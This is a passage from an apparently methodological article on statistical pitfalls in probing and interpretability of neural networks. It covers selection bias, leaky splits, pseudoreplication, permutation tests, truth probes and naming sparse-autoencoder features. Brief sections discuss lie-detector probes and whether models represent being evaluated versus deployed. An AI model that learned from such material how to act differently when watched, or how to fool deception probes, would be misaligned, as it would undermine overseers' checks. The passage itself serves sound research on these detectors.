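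Selecting by activation can also make an ineffective edit look effective. Suppose she rewrites the top 5% of texts to remove the sport, and activations before and after any such rewriting correlate at 0.7. The average activation will fall from 2.06 to about 1.44 even if removing the sport does nothing, because incidental wording was part of what made the original texts extreme. Rewriting the texts but leaving the sport in would produce the same fall. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar error in neuroscience, where researchers find no overall effect of a manipulation, divide the neurons by their activity before it, and then find that the quiet ones became more active.

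### Keeping only the inputs where the model behaves as expected

Researchers often discard examples on which the model did not do what they wanted. This is reasonable if the claim is about the behaviour itself. A study of refusal, for example, needs requests that the model refused.

Choosing examples by the model's behaviour is a problem if the claim is about a supposed cause of that behaviour. Suppose a researcher claims that a direction represents how harmful a request is, and tests this only on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Suppose also that the direction is in fact unrelated to harm, and that the model refuses a request exactly when its score along the direction is above zero. Over all the requests, the AUROC for harmfulness is 0.5. After the filtering, every harmful request scores above zero and no harmless one does, so the AUROC is 1.

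The score will usually determine the behaviour only in part. Suppose the model refuses when some normally distributed internal quantity is above zero, and the score is also normally distributed and has a correlation of *r* with that quantity. If neither is related to harm, the AUROC after filtering is

½ + (2/π) arcsin(*r*/√2).

With *r* = 0.5, this gives 0.73. The requests she discarded are the most informative because they reverse the usual pairing of harm and refusal, much as the sentiment example reversed the pairing of sentiment and genre. If the direction represents harm rather than refusal, the harmful requests that the model answered should still score above the harmless ones that it refused.

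### Choosing the layer or threshold on test scores

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer to probe, so they try several and report the best. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much this choice matters for six networks trained on EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. They trained a linear probe at each stage of a network, then compared the test score of the stage that did best on the test set with the test score of the stage that did best on a separate validation set.

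Choosing the best layer on the test set raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in the worst case. It also guaranteed that the chosen layer would score at least as well as the output layer, which was one of the candidates. When the layer was chosen on validation data instead, it scored below the output layer in 9 of the 36 cases.

Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed twelve layers per model, the average inflation was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. Correlation between the layers' errors may help explain why the results differ. Suppose 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.88 on average. But all the layers process the same test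 examples, and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best layer will score only about 0.83 on average. The bias is therefore worst when the test set is small and the candidates differ from one another.

Choosing a threshold on the same examples used to measure accuracy also inflates the accuracy. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't use a threshold. If a score is pure noise and a researcher picks the threshold that best separates 50 positives from 50 comparison examples, the score's accuracy on those examples will average about 56%.

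### Labels computed from the model's input

Circularity can also enter through the labels, if the rule that produced them uses any of the model's inputs. *False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) studies this problem in ordinary predictive models and cites a review of 22 machine-learning studies on predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. All but one of the studies labelled patients with a fixed rule based on clinical measurements, and commonly used datasets include those same measurements. A model can then get excellent results by working out the rule, which doctors already know.

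Hagmann and Riezler's main experiment was on searching for earlier patents relevant to a new one. A document was labelled relevant if the inventor or an examiner had cited it, or if it belonged to the same family of patents. Three of the five input features, the citation features, recorded these same facts, and the other two measured text similarity. A neural network trained on all five features had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 100% on 500 held-out queries. A second network, trained without the citation features, reached 75.9%. When Hagmann and Riezler set the citation features to zero in the test data, the first network's F1 score fell to 0%, because it had not learned to use the text similarity that the second network used successfully.

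They also propose a test for finding such features when nobody has documented the labelling rule. It uses a generalised additive model, which predicts the label from a sum of curves, *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …, with one curve per feature and optional terms for pairs. The fit is measured by *D*², which is 1 if the model reproduces the labels perfectly and 0 if it does no better than a constant. The test has two steps:

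1. Fit a model to every subset of the features, and find the simplest one with a *D*² close to 1.
2. Fit a model to all the features, and check that the curves for the features outside that subset are flat at zero.

In the patent data, the three citation features alone gave a *D*² of 100%. The two similarity features alone gave 62%, but their curves became flat once the citation features were included. The test gave the same result for a liver function score that hospitals compute from the level of bilirubin in the blood. Four other measurements explained 26% of the deviance when bilirubin was left out, but added nothing once it was included. A researcher can test a trained network whose data is unavailable by fitting the additive model to the network's predictions instead of the labels.

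The test is most useful when there are few features and people know what each one means. The 45 clinical measurements in the liver data have about 35 trillion non-empty subsets. Hagmann and Riezler reduced the measurements to five, which have 31, before testing the network. Random errors in the labels would keep *D*² below 1 even if a rule had produced all the other labels.

The same circularity can occur with language models, even though their text input has no short list of features to search. If researchers use a word list to label texts as angry, a probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting the listed words. As with the mislabelled sports texts, a held-out test set would not reveal this. The researchers need labels from a source that doesn't use the list.

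### A separate selection set

The simplest way to avoid circularity when choosing units, layers or thresholds is to choose them on one part of the data and measure on another. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, explain that ordinary confidence intervals remain valid on the second part whatever the researcher did with the first, including unplanned or unrecorded exploration. The two parts must have independent noise, so related examples, such as a claim and its negation, should be in the same part.

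Splitting the texts makes the estimate less precise. In the example with 16,384 features, the researcher could choose a feature on 25 texts from each set and measure it on the other 25. The measured difference would then have the correct expected value of zero, but its standard error would rise from 0.2 to 0.28. She can also use the held-out texts only once, because if she sees a disappointing result and chooses another feature, those texts have become selection data.

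Layers can often be chosen using only the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests all 32 layers of a model and selects the earliest one with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data, so the evaluation sets cannot influence the choice.

A choice made this way may suit the test data poorly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a generic validation procedure picked unusually early layers for two existing deception probes, and these layers gave weak or near-chance results on most evaluations. For their main results, the researchers used later layers chosen with role-play data, and they also reported results from the early layers. This seems fair to the existing probes, but it shows how much a negative result about a probe can depend on the data used to choose its layer.

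The kinds of data in the selection set also matter. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured how much AUROC fell when probes trained on textbook-style medical text were tested on other styles. On the same held-out facts, the average fall was 0.080 when the researchers chose one layer per model using all the styles, and 0.160 when they chose it using textbook text alone. The smaller figure is appropriate if the people deploying the probe will have examples of every style, but it understates the loss on an unanticipated style.

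Rare features are hard to test in practice because held-out text may contain too few examples of them. In *Null Controls*, the top tokens of the twelve features that first appeared most selective occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for a test. A feature that does well on new inputs may still depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features chosen for their large effect on the model's output often do not reappear with a different seed.

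Above all, splitting a dataset leaves its confounds in both parts. The genre detector from the sentiment example would pass easily.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting recovers much of the precision that a single split loses. The researcher divides the data into, say, five folds. For each fold, she makes all her choices using the other four and measures the result on the fold she held out. She then averages the five results. In the example with 16,384 features, each fold would contain 10 texts from each set. The standard error would be 0.45 for a single fold's result but roughly 0.2 for the average, about the same as using all the data once.

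Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that a researcher must repeat the whole selection for every fold. If she picks the features using all the data and cross-validates only the classifier, she repeats the mistake that made a task seem decodable from random numbers.

Cross-fitting also allows a fair comparison of selection rules. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) used six rules to choose sets of up to ten features on the training folds, then set those features to zero on the held-out fold and measured the change in the model's answers. Features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or classifier coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. The attribution rule picks features for their estimated effect on the answer, so measuring that effect on the training folds would have favoured it automatically.

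However, the average score measures the selection procedure and may not describe any particular unit or layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model would solve a programming task, using 50 random splits of 444 tasks and choosing the layer within each split's training data. Layer 30 was chosen 16 times and layer 29 was chosen 13 times, while the other 21 choices were spread over six more layers. This supports the claim that correctness is decodable from that part of the network, but not a claim that layer 30 is special. The 50 results also come from overlapping sets of tasks, so they are far from 50 independent replications.

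### Repeating the selection on shuffled labels

A permutation test keeps all the data together and estimates what the search would find by chance. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns every step of the analysis, and records the final score. If *b* of *N* shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the *p*-value is (*b* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Physicists searching for new particles do something similar when they compute a "global" *p*-value. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that this value accounts for all the places where a signal could have appeared.

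In the example with 16,384 features, selecting the best feature again in each shuffled run would give a difference of about 0.8, so the original 0.79 would look unremarkable. If the researcher kept the original feature and shuffled only the labels used to score it, almost no shuffled run would reach 0.79, and she would wrongly conclude that the feature was significant.

A permutation test can repeat every selection step only if those steps are known. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) studied ten attention heads (components of a language model's layers) that it had selected for their apparent role in social bias. Rerunning the selection as the paper described it recovered only 3 of the 10, and correcting one choice, the reference layer, brought this to 7. A permutation test based on the written description would therefore have tested a different procedure from the one that selected the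 heads.

A very small *p*-value shows that the labels are related to something in the activations, but that could be a confound. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes to predict which prompts would lead a 70-billion-parameter model to give an unusual kind of response. From layer 16 onwards, the probes beat all 200 shuffled runs (*p* ≈ 0.005), and their balanced accuracy peaked at 0.87. But a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses still reached 0.72, apparently because the prompts that led to them in the larger model were more ambiguous. Jeon and colleagues ran a related check with untrained copies of their EEG networks. On sleep and emotion tasks, the untrained copy did at least as well as the trained network for half of the models, even though the choice of layer was no longer circular.

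Shuffling labels can also miss circularity. *Mass-Univariate Hypothesis Testing on MEEG Data using Cross-Validation* (2014) defends a multi-step analysis of brain recordings against the charge of double dipping, partly on the grounds that 1,000 runs with shuffled labels produced no significant results. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend running the full analysis on null data, but warn that passing does not prove an analysis sound. In their simulated region, the bias appears only when there is a real effect for the selection to find. With all the labels shuffled, comparing A with D would rarely identify a region, so the biased comparison of A with B would hardly ever be made.

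### A selected effect may still be real

An effect found through a circular analysis may still be real. In the brain-imaging data, the result for the type of object survived the correction and the result for the task did not, but the flawed analysis gave no way to tell which one would.

Selection does less harm when the signal is stronger. Neufeld and colleagues simulated picking the largest of several noisy estimates and computing an ordinary 90% confidence interval for it. With no signal, the interval contained the true value in only 0.85% of simulations. This rose to 77.9% with a medium signal and 88.8% with a strong one, close to the intended 90%. When one candidate is far ahead of the others, noise hardly affects which one is picked.

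Between these extremes, the winner's lead is often partly real and partly luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the real part, assuming normally distributed effects and errors. The winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is its measured lead multiplied by the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from true differences. Suppose the 16,384 features do differ in how they respond to ambition, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the measurement error is still 0.2. The share is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. The best feature's measured difference will be about 0.89, but its true difference will be only about 0.18 on average.

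This also affects how the researcher should plan a follow-up. To detect a difference of 0.89 with a power of 0.8, she would need about 20 fresh texts in each set. If the true difference is 0.18, a test of that size has about a 9% chance of detecting it, and she would need about 500 texts in each set for the same power. Failing to replicate the effect with 20 texts in each set would therefore be weak evidence that the feature does not respond to ambition.

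## What makes test data independent?

A separate test set removes the bias of double dipping only if it adds information that the first set did not contain. Data are *independent* if their selection and labelling did not depend on the result under test or on the data that suggested the hypothesis. Independence is a matter of degree, because training and test data can share templates, sources or rules of construction, and anything they share could explain a high score.

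The table shows four ways test data can be new for a truth probe trained on the *cities* statements ("The city of Paris is in France").

| What is new | Example | Explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | Other *cities* statements from a random split | The probe memorised exact statements | It memorised cities, countries or wording that occur in both parts |
| Groups or templates | Statements about countries absent from the training data | It memorised facts about particular countries | It detects something that goes with truth throughout *cities*, such as predictability |
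| Source | Somebody else's true and false statements about animals | It detects a quirk of *cities* | It detects something that goes with truth in both sources |
| Construction rule | Statements containing "not" | It detects a correlate whose link to truth the new rule breaks | It detects a correlate whose link to truth survives the new rule |

A dataset can be new in some respects but not others. The negated version of *cities* follows a new rule but reuses the same cities, so a researcher who also wants new groups would need to negate only statements about held-out places. Datasets from different sources can also overlap, for example if both draw on Wikipedia.

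### Related rows on both sides of a split

A random split guarantees that the test rows are new, but they can still come from the same groups as the training rows. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) found a case where this overlap pushed a probe's accuracy far below chance. The probe was meant to detect when a passage contradicts what a language model remembers. Its training data came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that stores its examples in pairs. One passage contains the right answer to a question, and the other is a copy with that answer replaced by another entity of the same type. For example, if the question is who wrote *Hamlet*, one passage might name Shakespeare and its copy Dickens.

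When Yen split the rows at random, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. Splitting by example, so that both versions of a passage stayed together, gave 0.56 at layer 8 and about 0.88 at the best layer.

To see how accuracy can fall below 0.5, suppose that a layer contains no information about conflict, that the probe has enough weights to memorise its training rows, and that 80% of the rows are for training. About 80% of the test rows then have their partner in the training data, with the opposite label. Because the two passages are nearly identical, the probe gives the test row its partner's label, which is wrong. On the remaining 20%, its accuracy is at chance, so its expected accuracy overall is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A real probe memorises less perfectly and picks up some real signal, so 0.244 is plausible. Inverting its predictions would give 0.756, but that would mostly reflect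 how similar the paired passages are.

If related rows have the *same* label, as duplicates and paraphrases usually do, leakage raises the score instead. The memorising probe would then get 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 without any information about the concept. This is more dangerous because the score looks plausible. In a dataset with both kinds of related rows, the two errors could partly cancel.

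Yen concludes that researchers should not use accuracy from a leaky split to choose a layer. In this case, using the leaky split happened to lead to layer 20, which also averaged 0.88 when Yen split the data correctly.

Small true/false datasets can produce the same effect even without near-copies. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) reported some probe accuracies below 50%, which a discussion in the forum comments traced to the train/test split. The probes were trained on 80% of about 1,500 *cities* statements and 80% of as many negated ones, or about 2,400 statements in total. With 5,120 weights, a probe could fit almost any labels for these statements perfectly.

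Suppose the dataset has five true and five false statements about India. If the training data contains more true statements than false ones, the test data must contain more false ones than true ones. A probe that has learned only which label is more common for India will then tend to be wrong on the test data. If two of the ten statements are held out, there is a 4/9 chance that they have the same label, in which case the probe gets both wrong. Otherwise the training data contains four of each, and the probe has to guess at random. Its expected accuracy is 5/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.28.

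Marks reran the experiment on 10,000 texts with random endings, mainly to check that the very low accuracies did not occur in a larger dataset. One commenter suggested drawing the training and test sets with replacement. This stops the training set from determining which labels are left over, but it lets the same statement appear in both sets. Holding out whole countries avoids both problems, because the training data contains nothing about India from which to learn a majority label.

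### Choosing the groups

Grouped cross-validation extends this idea to every fold by assigning whole groups to folds, so that no group appears in both the training and test data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026), a study of demographic bias, used 340 sentence contexts, each combining a sentence frame with a profession, trait or activity. Hai and Li filled each context with each word of a contrasting pair, such as "man" and "woman", and with neutral words such as "person". They put all versions of a context in the same fold.

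Hai and Li also tested random folds, which raised the AUROC by at most 0.011 on two versions of GPT-2. The effect was small because each context appeared with both labels, so recognising a context did not help to predict the label. The marker words were also easy to detect. When every sentence contained one, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute, so random folds could not raise it. They still recommend grouped folds for natural text, where contexts and labels may be correlated, and suggest using the gap between random and grouped folds as an easy way to measure leakage.

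The groups held out for testing have to match the claim. Hai and Li held out contexts but used only eight pairs of marker words per attribute, so the same words occurred in the training and test data. Their folds therefore test whether a probe can detect the same gender words in new contexts. A claim about gendered words in general would also require holding out word pairs, for example by testing on "aunt" and "uncle" after training on other words.

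The choice of groups may matter more in a later experiment from the same study. Hai and Li labelled neutral sentences about 16 professions by whether men or women dominate the profession. With grouped folds, probes trained on these sentences reached an AUROC of 1.000 in every model, and Hai and Li concluded that the activations fully encode occupational stereotypes. But if each group was still one profession in one sentence frame, as in their main protocol, almost every profession in a test fold also appeared in the training data in another frame. A probe could then get a perfect score by memorising the labels of 16 professions. Grouping the folds by profession would test whether the probe had learned anything more general.

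### Effective sample size

Related rows also make a result look more precise than it is, even if none of them leak between training and test. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes pseudoreplication as the error of treating related observations as independent. In one of his examples, researchers test ten rats on three days each and analyse the results as 30 independent observations. This gives a *p*-value of 0.045 for the difference between treated and untreated rats. With the same test statistic and the correct sample size of ten, the *p*-value would be 0.069. Lazic found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

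The size of the problem depends on the *intraclass correlation r*, the share of the variance that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if sentences from the same template are no more alike in their scores than other sentences, and 1 if they all have the same score. For *n* observations in groups of *m*, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls the denominator the design effect and uses it to work out how many more students a study needs when it assigns whole seminar groups to treatments.

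Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences from 50 templates, with 20 sentences per template and *r* = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the sentences carry about as much information as 1,000/10.5 ≈ 95 independent ones. Adding another 1,000 sentences from the same templates would raise this only to 98, and adding more from those templates could never raise it above 50/0.5 = 100. If the 1,000 new sentences came from 50 new templates instead, it would rise to 190.

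A smaller effective sample size can change the conclusion. If a score is unrelated to the labels, its AUROC has a standard error of √((*n*₊ + *n*₋ + 1)/(12*n*₊*n*₋)), where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 500 of each, the standard error is 0.018, so an AUROC of 0.56 is more than three standard errors above chance. With an effective total of 95, the standard error is about 0.06, and the same AUROC is one standard error above chance.

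The calculation assumes that each template supplies only positive or only negative sentences. If every template supplies equal numbers of both, a template that raises all its scores equally doesn't affect the comparison, and the result can be more precise than with 1,000 unrelated sentences. But if the score gap between positive and negative sentences varies across templates, the number of templates again limits how precisely the researcher can estimate the average gap for new templates.

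Hai and Li's profession data shows how much this can matter. They applied gender probes trained only on sentences with marker words to neutral sentences about professions. The AUROC for the stereotype was between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the model, and every *p*-value was below 0.00003. The largest *p*-value matches a test that treats all 160 sentences as independent. If sentences about the same profession get similar scores, there are effectively only 16 observations, nine for male-dominated professions and seven for female-dominated ones. An AUROC of 0.69 would then have a *p*-value of about 0.1, while 0.87 would still be significant at about 0.006. The effect may well be real, since it appeared in all six models, but all six were tested on the same professions and four are from the GPT-2 family.

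Repeating an analysis on the same data does not create independent observations. Hai and Li ran each cross-validation with five random splits and checked their significance test on pure noise. Treating the five results as independent gave false positives 22 to 32% of the time, or 37% in a setting with duplicated rows, instead of the intended 5%. They therefore averaged the five results without claiming any extra precision, and widened the standard error by a further 40% because the folds of a cross-validation also depend on one another. These changes lowered the false-positive rate to between 2 and 4%.

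Grouping does not always matter. Yen had 67 positive examples from biographies of 63 people, so few examples came from the same person. Resampling people instead of examples barely changed the 95% confidence interval for one AUROC, from 0.863–0.940 to 0.866–0.939.

### A new source

Data from a new source can reveal that a probe depends on the style of its training data. To check for this, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, rendered image datasets in two visual styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, using the same set of underlying variables. A researcher can then train a probe for an object's position on one style and test it on the other. If the probe fails, a change in the definition of position can't be the cause, because both datasets use the same definition.

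Kutluozen and colleagues treat success on the second style as necessary but not sufficient for a representation in which the variables account for most of the variation in the activations. Their simulation supports this caution. On data from outside the training distribution, random, untrained networks did worse than trained ones at small and moderate sizes but almost caught up at large ones. Probes can therefore transfer well on a wide enough network even if the network has learned nothing about the variables.

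An AUROC may also fail to show how much the separation between classes changes with a new data source. Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their template sentences, kept 208 pairs that preserved the marker words, and repeated the analysis. The AUROC stayed between 0.984 and 1.000, but the distance between the two classes, relative to the spread within them, fell by 43 to 76%. The templates had made the classes look much further apart than they were in more natural wording, and the AUROC was too close to its maximum to show this.

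A test set from a new source can also be too easy. Yen applied the NQ-Swap probe to a different task, in which a language model split biographies into separate claims. Yen had changed a year in each biography, and the model sometimes restored the original. In the last layer, the probe separated 108 claims with the original year from 62 with the altered one, with an AUROC of 0.98. But in the same layer, the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. The data was independent of the probe's training, but the two sets of claims differed along so many directions that the probe's high AUROC was weak evidence that a single representation of conflict serves both tasks. At layer 20, which had the highest accuracy on NQ-Swap, the probe's AUROC on these claims was only 0.63.

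### Negation as a new construction rule

Truth probes show why testing on new topics may not be enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and tested them on topics absent from the training data. The probes scored well above chance, so they had not just memorised facts. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, then tested probes of this kind on negated statements and found that they did not generalise reliably.

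Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this failure in *Truth is Universal*, the source of the negated datasets described earlier. They found two directions in activation space. One separates true from false statements regardless of negation, and the other separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements.

Write *t* = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* = 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Ignoring noise, a probe that gives weights *a* and *b* to the two directions computes the score

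*s* = *at* + *btp*.

On affirmative statements, *p* = 1, so the score is (*a* + *b*)*t*. Any positive weights give an AUROC of 1, so more data of the same kind will not reveal which direction the probe relies on. On negated statements, the score is (*a* − *b*)*t*, and the AUROC is 1 if *a* is larger than *b*, 0.5 if they are equal, and 0 if *b* is larger.

Held-out topics could not expose the problem because affirmative statements about new topics have the same *p*. The failure on negated statements was good evidence that those probes did not track truth in general. It was much weaker evidence that the models lacked a representation of truth, since a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can learn to rely on the general direction.

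A probe could still pass a negation test without tracking truth, by combining the presence of the word "not" with whether the city and country match. To tell the difference, a researcher needs statements where that combination gives the wrong answer, such as "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain".

### Sixteen pairs and four datasets

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) present evidence that seems at first to satisfy most of these conditions. They asked whether six open language models represent the difference between being evaluated and being used normally. They built a concept vector at each layer from 16 pairs of prompts taken from earlier work. The prompts in each pair set the same task but frame it differently, with wording such as "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

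They then scored prompts from four other datasets. Real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat represented normal use. The evaluation prompts came from GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MASK (a test of honesty under pressure). For every model, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7.

Heidari and colleagues argue that the vector's construction was independent of its evaluation because none of the 16 pairs came from the four datasets. They add that the prompts in each pair have the same topic, style and length, so the vector is unlikely to reflect unrelated features. Both points are strengths, and the first means that the vector cannot have been fitted to test prompts or to quirks in examples from WildChat or MASK.

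The vector may still respond to something besides evaluation. For example, "AI evaluator" is more technical and formal than "real user", so a vector averaged over 16 such differences could partly reflect formality. If MASK prompts are also more formal than WildChat prompts, the vector will separate them for that reason. Using different sources doesn't prevent this, because the same confound can occur in both the pairs and the test data. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the test datasets differ in topic, style and length, and they cite a warning that prompt format can confound such probes.

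The four datasets also provide less evidence than one might expect, because the reported AUROCs use only two of them. They compare 100 evaluation prompts, all from MASK, with 100 normal prompts, all from WildChat. GSM8K and TruthfulQA were used to set a threshold for a separate measure of accuracy.

Lazic describes a biological experiment with the same structure. Researchers treat one rat, leave another untreated, and examine 100 cells from each. They have 200 measurements, but any natural difference between the two rats looks like an effect of the treatment. With enough cells they can always find a difference, because no two rats are identical. Any two prompt datasets also differ. Many MASK prompts assign the model a role, such as a supermarket manager who must hide the reason for a closure, and press it to say something untrue. A vector that responds to role-play could separate these prompts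 from WildChat prompts without representing evaluation.

The AUROCs are probably not due to chance. With 100 prompts in each set, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.7 is too high to be chance even after picking the best of several dozen layers. Heidari and colleagues also found that random directions stayed close to 0.5, so an arbitrary direction probably would not have worked. This does not rule out a direction for role-play or formality, because a random draw would rarely hit one.

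Heidari and colleagues' results for one model, Nemotron3-49B, are harder to reconcile with a general representation of evaluation. At the last token, the vector separated the datasets only in the earliest layers. When they averaged the scores over all tokens, the middle layers separated MASK from WildChat with an AUROC of about 0.3, in the opposite direction from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. They describe the separation as real but its sign as "benchmark-dependent". If the score measured evaluation, all three benchmarks should fall on the same side of WildChat. One would expect a reversal if it measured a property that varies between benchmarks, such as style or topic.

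Pushing activations towards the vector's evaluation side made three of the four models tested this way talk more about being evaluated, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0–3 scale. This is more direct evidence that the vector contains something related to evaluation, as one would expect from the wording of the pairs, but it does not show that the same component separates MASK from WildChat.

Disjoint sources were therefore not enough here, mainly because there were too few of them. In a permutation test that treats each source as one observation, having one source per class allows only two ways to assign the labels, so the *p*-value cannot be lower than 0.5, however many prompts each source contains. Including GSM8K and TruthfulQA would give three evaluation sources and one normal source, which would lower the minimum to 0.25. Four sources of each kind would allow 70 assignments and lower the minimum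 to about 0.014. The sources within each class would still need to vary in style and topic, since four role-play benchmarks would have the same confound as one.

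## How is a concept guessed from a unit's strongest activations tested?

Researchers studying a single unit often start without a concept. A researcher runs a large corpus through the network, collects the inputs that activate the unit most, and looks for something they share. If the top ten texts are all about people trying to get promoted, she might name the unit "ambition". She then scores the name by how well it fits the unit's activations.

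A concept guessed from the texts that most strongly activate a unit cannot be tested on those same texts, because it was chosen to fit them. If new texts are also selected for strong activation, they show how often the concept is present when the unit is strongly active, but not how often the concept appears without activating the unit.

### A unit can fit its name and miss most of the concept

A unit *fires* on a text if its activation exceeds a threshold, usually zero for a sparse autoencoder feature. Suppose 10,000 texts in a corpus of a million express ambition, and a unit fires on 1,000 texts, 950 of which express ambition. Anyone who reads those 1,000 texts will find that the name "ambition" fits the unit very well, but the unit fires on only 9.5% of the texts that express ambition.

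The 95% is the unit's *precision*, and the 9.5% is its *sensitivity*, the share of texts with the concept on which it fires. Its *specificity*, the share of texts without the concept on which it does not fire, is 99.995%, because it fires on only 50 of those 990,000 texts. High specificity doesn't mean much in a unit that rarely fires, since one that fired on 1,000 texts at random would have a specificity of 99.9%.

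The strongest activations can also be unrepresentative of the weaker ones. Suppose another unit fires on 10,000 of the million texts. Of the 1,000 texts that activate it most strongly, 95% are ambitious, but only 20% of the other 9,000 are. Its overall precision is then 27.5%, although its top texts look just as convincing.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) raises both problems with studies that had people rate neuron descriptions against the most strongly activating inputs. It recommends measuring the correlation between description and activation over all inputs. For the first unit above, the correlation between ambition and firing is only 0.30.

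### One neuron, several patterns

The choice of corpus can also determine the name given to a unit. In an early demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 sentences from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the final layer computes for a special token at the start of the input.

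The Quora sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering data, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking objects out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these sources could easily have been confident in the wrong concept.

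To find out how common this was, the researchers showed pairs of annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, and others randomly chosen sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
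|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the corpora. Random directions were just as likely as neurons to have a clear theme in their top sentences, so such a theme was no evidence that a neuron was special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each corpus occupies a different region of that space, so the sentences furthest along a direction lie in a different place for each corpus. Neighbouring sentences also tend to be similar, so the furthest ones often share a theme even if that theme doesn't steadily strengthen along the direction. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

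Pooling the corpora might not reveal the problem. In 62% of comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations did not overlap, so all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. A pooled top ten would have shown only the pattern from the corpus with the stronger activations.

The study also found some directions with more stable meanings. The researchers divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. A random ordering would show such a trend 1.7% of the time. The trend appeared for 23 to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single corpus, and for 1.9% in all four corpora, which would practically never happen by chance. The paper recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets, which would have been enough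 to reject all three names for neuron 221.

### Scoring names automatically

Reading sentences by hand is too slow for an autoencoder with thousands of features. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, credit Bills and colleagues (2023) with the first automated procedure. In this procedure, one language model labels a neuron based on examples that activate it, and another uses the label to predict the neuron's activations on new text.

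van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, describe four scores that researchers now use. In *simulation*, the original method, the second model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In *detection*, it only has to say which passages activate the feature, and the score is an AUROC. *Fuzzing* asks whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the name, and *purity* measures whether passages that fit the name have the highest activations.

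Scoring a name on held-out text prevents it from doing well merely by describing the examples that suggested it. Including text that does not activate the feature penalises vague names. The name "English text" might fit every activating example, but it would also fit the non-activating ones, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for naming and scoring, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. The model that writes the name is given up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. A second model then classifies up to 50 activating examples from across that range and 50 random inactive ones. Sampling the whole range tests the name on weak activations too. In a harder test, the inactive examples activate a different feature with a similar direction.

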